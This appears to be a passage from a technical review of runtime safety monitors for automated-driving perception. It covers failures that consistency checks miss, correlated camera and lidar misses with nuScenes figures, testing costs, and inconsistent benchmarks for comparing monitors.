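Some errors pass a consistency check no matter how well developers tune it. The simplest case is an object that the detector never detects, so it never gets a track. A second sensor or an occupancy grid could reveal the object. A trained monitor such as TRIM, by Yatbaz and colleagues, could too, but with many false alarms. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes another trained monitor, which uses a foundation model (a large network trained on very broad data) to predict when the detector misses a person. It is meant to catch failures in which the detector's internal features look normal, but it still needs an image in which the person is visible.

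Checks for consistency over time miss a wrong class that never changes, such as the pedestrian labelled as a statue in the FAME tests. An occupancy grid can't reveal this error either. A separately trained network on another sensor might give a different label. A rule that combines class with movement could also flag the error once the pedestrian starts walking, but not while the pedestrian is waiting at the kerb.

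Fog can affect several sensors at once. It takes contrast from the camera image and also scatters the lidar's light. To grade the severity of fog, Possenti and colleagues multiply the intensity of each lidar return by

exp(−2σr), with σ = 3.912 / V,

where r is the distance to the object and V the visibility, both in metres. With 100 metres of visibility, only about 4% of the usual intensity comes back from an object 40 metres away. The camera and the lidar might then both report an empty road, and two empty lists agree. A radar could contradict them. Without one, the monitor has to examine the data instead of the detections, for example by checking whether the image has enough contrast or the lidar has received the usual number of returns.

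If a sensor turns in its mounting, it reports everything it detects in the wrong place. The displacement hardly changes between frames, so each object still follows a smooth path. Comparing sensors can reveal the error, but only if it exceeds the matching tolerance. A monitor that accepts differences of 2.5 metres, as in the tests on Apollo, would miss a sideways rotation of about 3.5 degrees for an object 40 metres away. If a bent roof rack moves the camera and the lidar together, their detections still match. The car's motion sensors offer a separate reference. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method by Li and colleagues that checks the camera's alignment by comparing the car's measured motion with how road features move through the image.

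A frozen frame makes detections look perfectly consistent because the detector keeps receiving the same image. In Possenti and colleagues' software, a failed camera keeps repeating its last good image. If the car is moving, a tracker that corrects for the car's own motion can detect the error quickly. At 15 metres per second and ten frames per second, a parked vehicle ahead should be 3 metres closer after two frames, but in the frozen image it stays where it was. If the car is waiting at a crossing, stationary objects should stay in place, so the monitor won't detect the fault and will miss a pedestrian who has stepped in front of the car. Checking timestamps helps if the software reports the image's true age. Comparing raw images works even with a false timestamp, because sensor noise makes it almost impossible for two real images to match in every pixel.

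Two networks trained on the same recordings can also miss the same unfamiliar object. A geometric obstacle check is again the best candidate for detecting the error, because it needs no training data.

### When sensors fail together

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

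Now suppose that the lidar also misses a tenth of the objects that the camera misses, perhaps because dark clothing at night reflects little of either headlight or laser. The probability becomes

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Each sensor still misses 1% of objects, so testing them separately would not reveal the tenfold increase in objects that both miss. Improving the camera may not help either. If engineers halve its miss rate by fixing only misses on objects the lidar already detects, both sensors will still miss the same 1 object in 1,000. Shared errors also lead a monitor to flag the wrong sensor as faulty when a third sensor correctly disagrees with the other two.

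Statisticians describe the connection with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two sensors with the same error rate always fail together. For two sensors that each have error rate p, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

The 1-in-1,000 example corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09. Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher values for neural networks that classified small images, such as handwritten characters. Even networks with separate training data, different designs and different starting weights had a correlation close to 0.60. At an error rate of 1%, two such networks would fail together in about 1 of 166 cases.

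They also trained groups of up to five networks with a penalty for making the same errors. This could lower the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to match independent systems. These were small academic tasks, so the 0.60 figure may not apply to a car.

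*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, compares a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. The fourth column below multiplies the two miss rates, which gives the rate at which both detectors would miss an object if their errors were independent.

| Distance | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
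|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Joint misses were more common at every distance than they would be if the sensors' misses were independent, and almost twice as common within 10 metres, where they matter most. This is probably partly because a vehicle that hides a pedestrian from the camera usually hides them from the lidar too.

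The miss rates are high partly because the test was strict. A detection counted only if its box, viewed from above, overlapped the labelled one with an IoU above 0.3. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, a sideways error of 27 centimetres is enough to fail. A car would therefore still have braked for many of the objects counted as missed, and the table is better evidence that errors coincide than of how often they do.

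Independence matters because it would greatly reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much driving it would take to prove directly that a perception system causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Even under their most favourable assumptions, it would take 15 billion kilometres without a fatal error, or 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling the frames by hand would have cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent systems would each need only about 260,000 kilometres of testing, because both would have to fail at once. This would reduce the total data needed by a factor of roughly 28,700.

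*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) relies on this multiplication to argue for separate sensing channels, each able to support safe driving on its own. It also warns that overlapping fields of view don't make sensors independent, particularly if software combines them into a single channel. But separate channels aren't guaranteed to be independent either, as the nuScenes figures show. Developers have to measure how often both channels fail on the same object, which they need recordings of both running together to do.

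### Comparing one monitor with another

In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers chose test data and measures to suit their own applications, which made monitors hard to compare. Studies also disagreed on what a monitor should detect. Some counted an alarm as correct if the image was unlike the training data, while others did so only if the network had made an error.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 foggy images, and the detector was right in 80 of them. If the training data contained no fog, all 100 alarms are correct when the monitor is judged by whether it recognises unfamiliar data, but 80 are false when it is judged by whether it catches the detector's errors. The survey reports that most monitors built to recognise unfamiliar data produced many false alarms and missed many failures when researchers judged them by the network's errors. Ferreira and colleagues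 prefer this second definition and call for a common benchmark with several applications and measures.

No such benchmark for driving monitors seems to have become established since, although Salvi and colleagues (2025) used an existing evaluation framework that measures safety gain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) still describe the research as fragmented. They sort monitors into three types: those that check for operating conditions outside the permitted range, for data unlike the training data, or for abnormal behaviour of the network. They also propose common safety measures, but demonstrate them on detecting runways in images taken from landing aircraft.

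Even recent monitors with the same purpose define errors differently. *LFA* (2026), which watches for objects that a camera detector misses, counts a frame as wrong if any labelled object lacks a detection of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. It notes that earlier monitors learned from the average precision of a whole frame, which can hide a single missed object. TRIM accepts any detection of the right class within 3 metres and ignores objects outside a strip of road. A car reported 2 metres too far to the left could be an error in one test and a correct detection in the other, so readers can't tell from the published scores which monitor is better.
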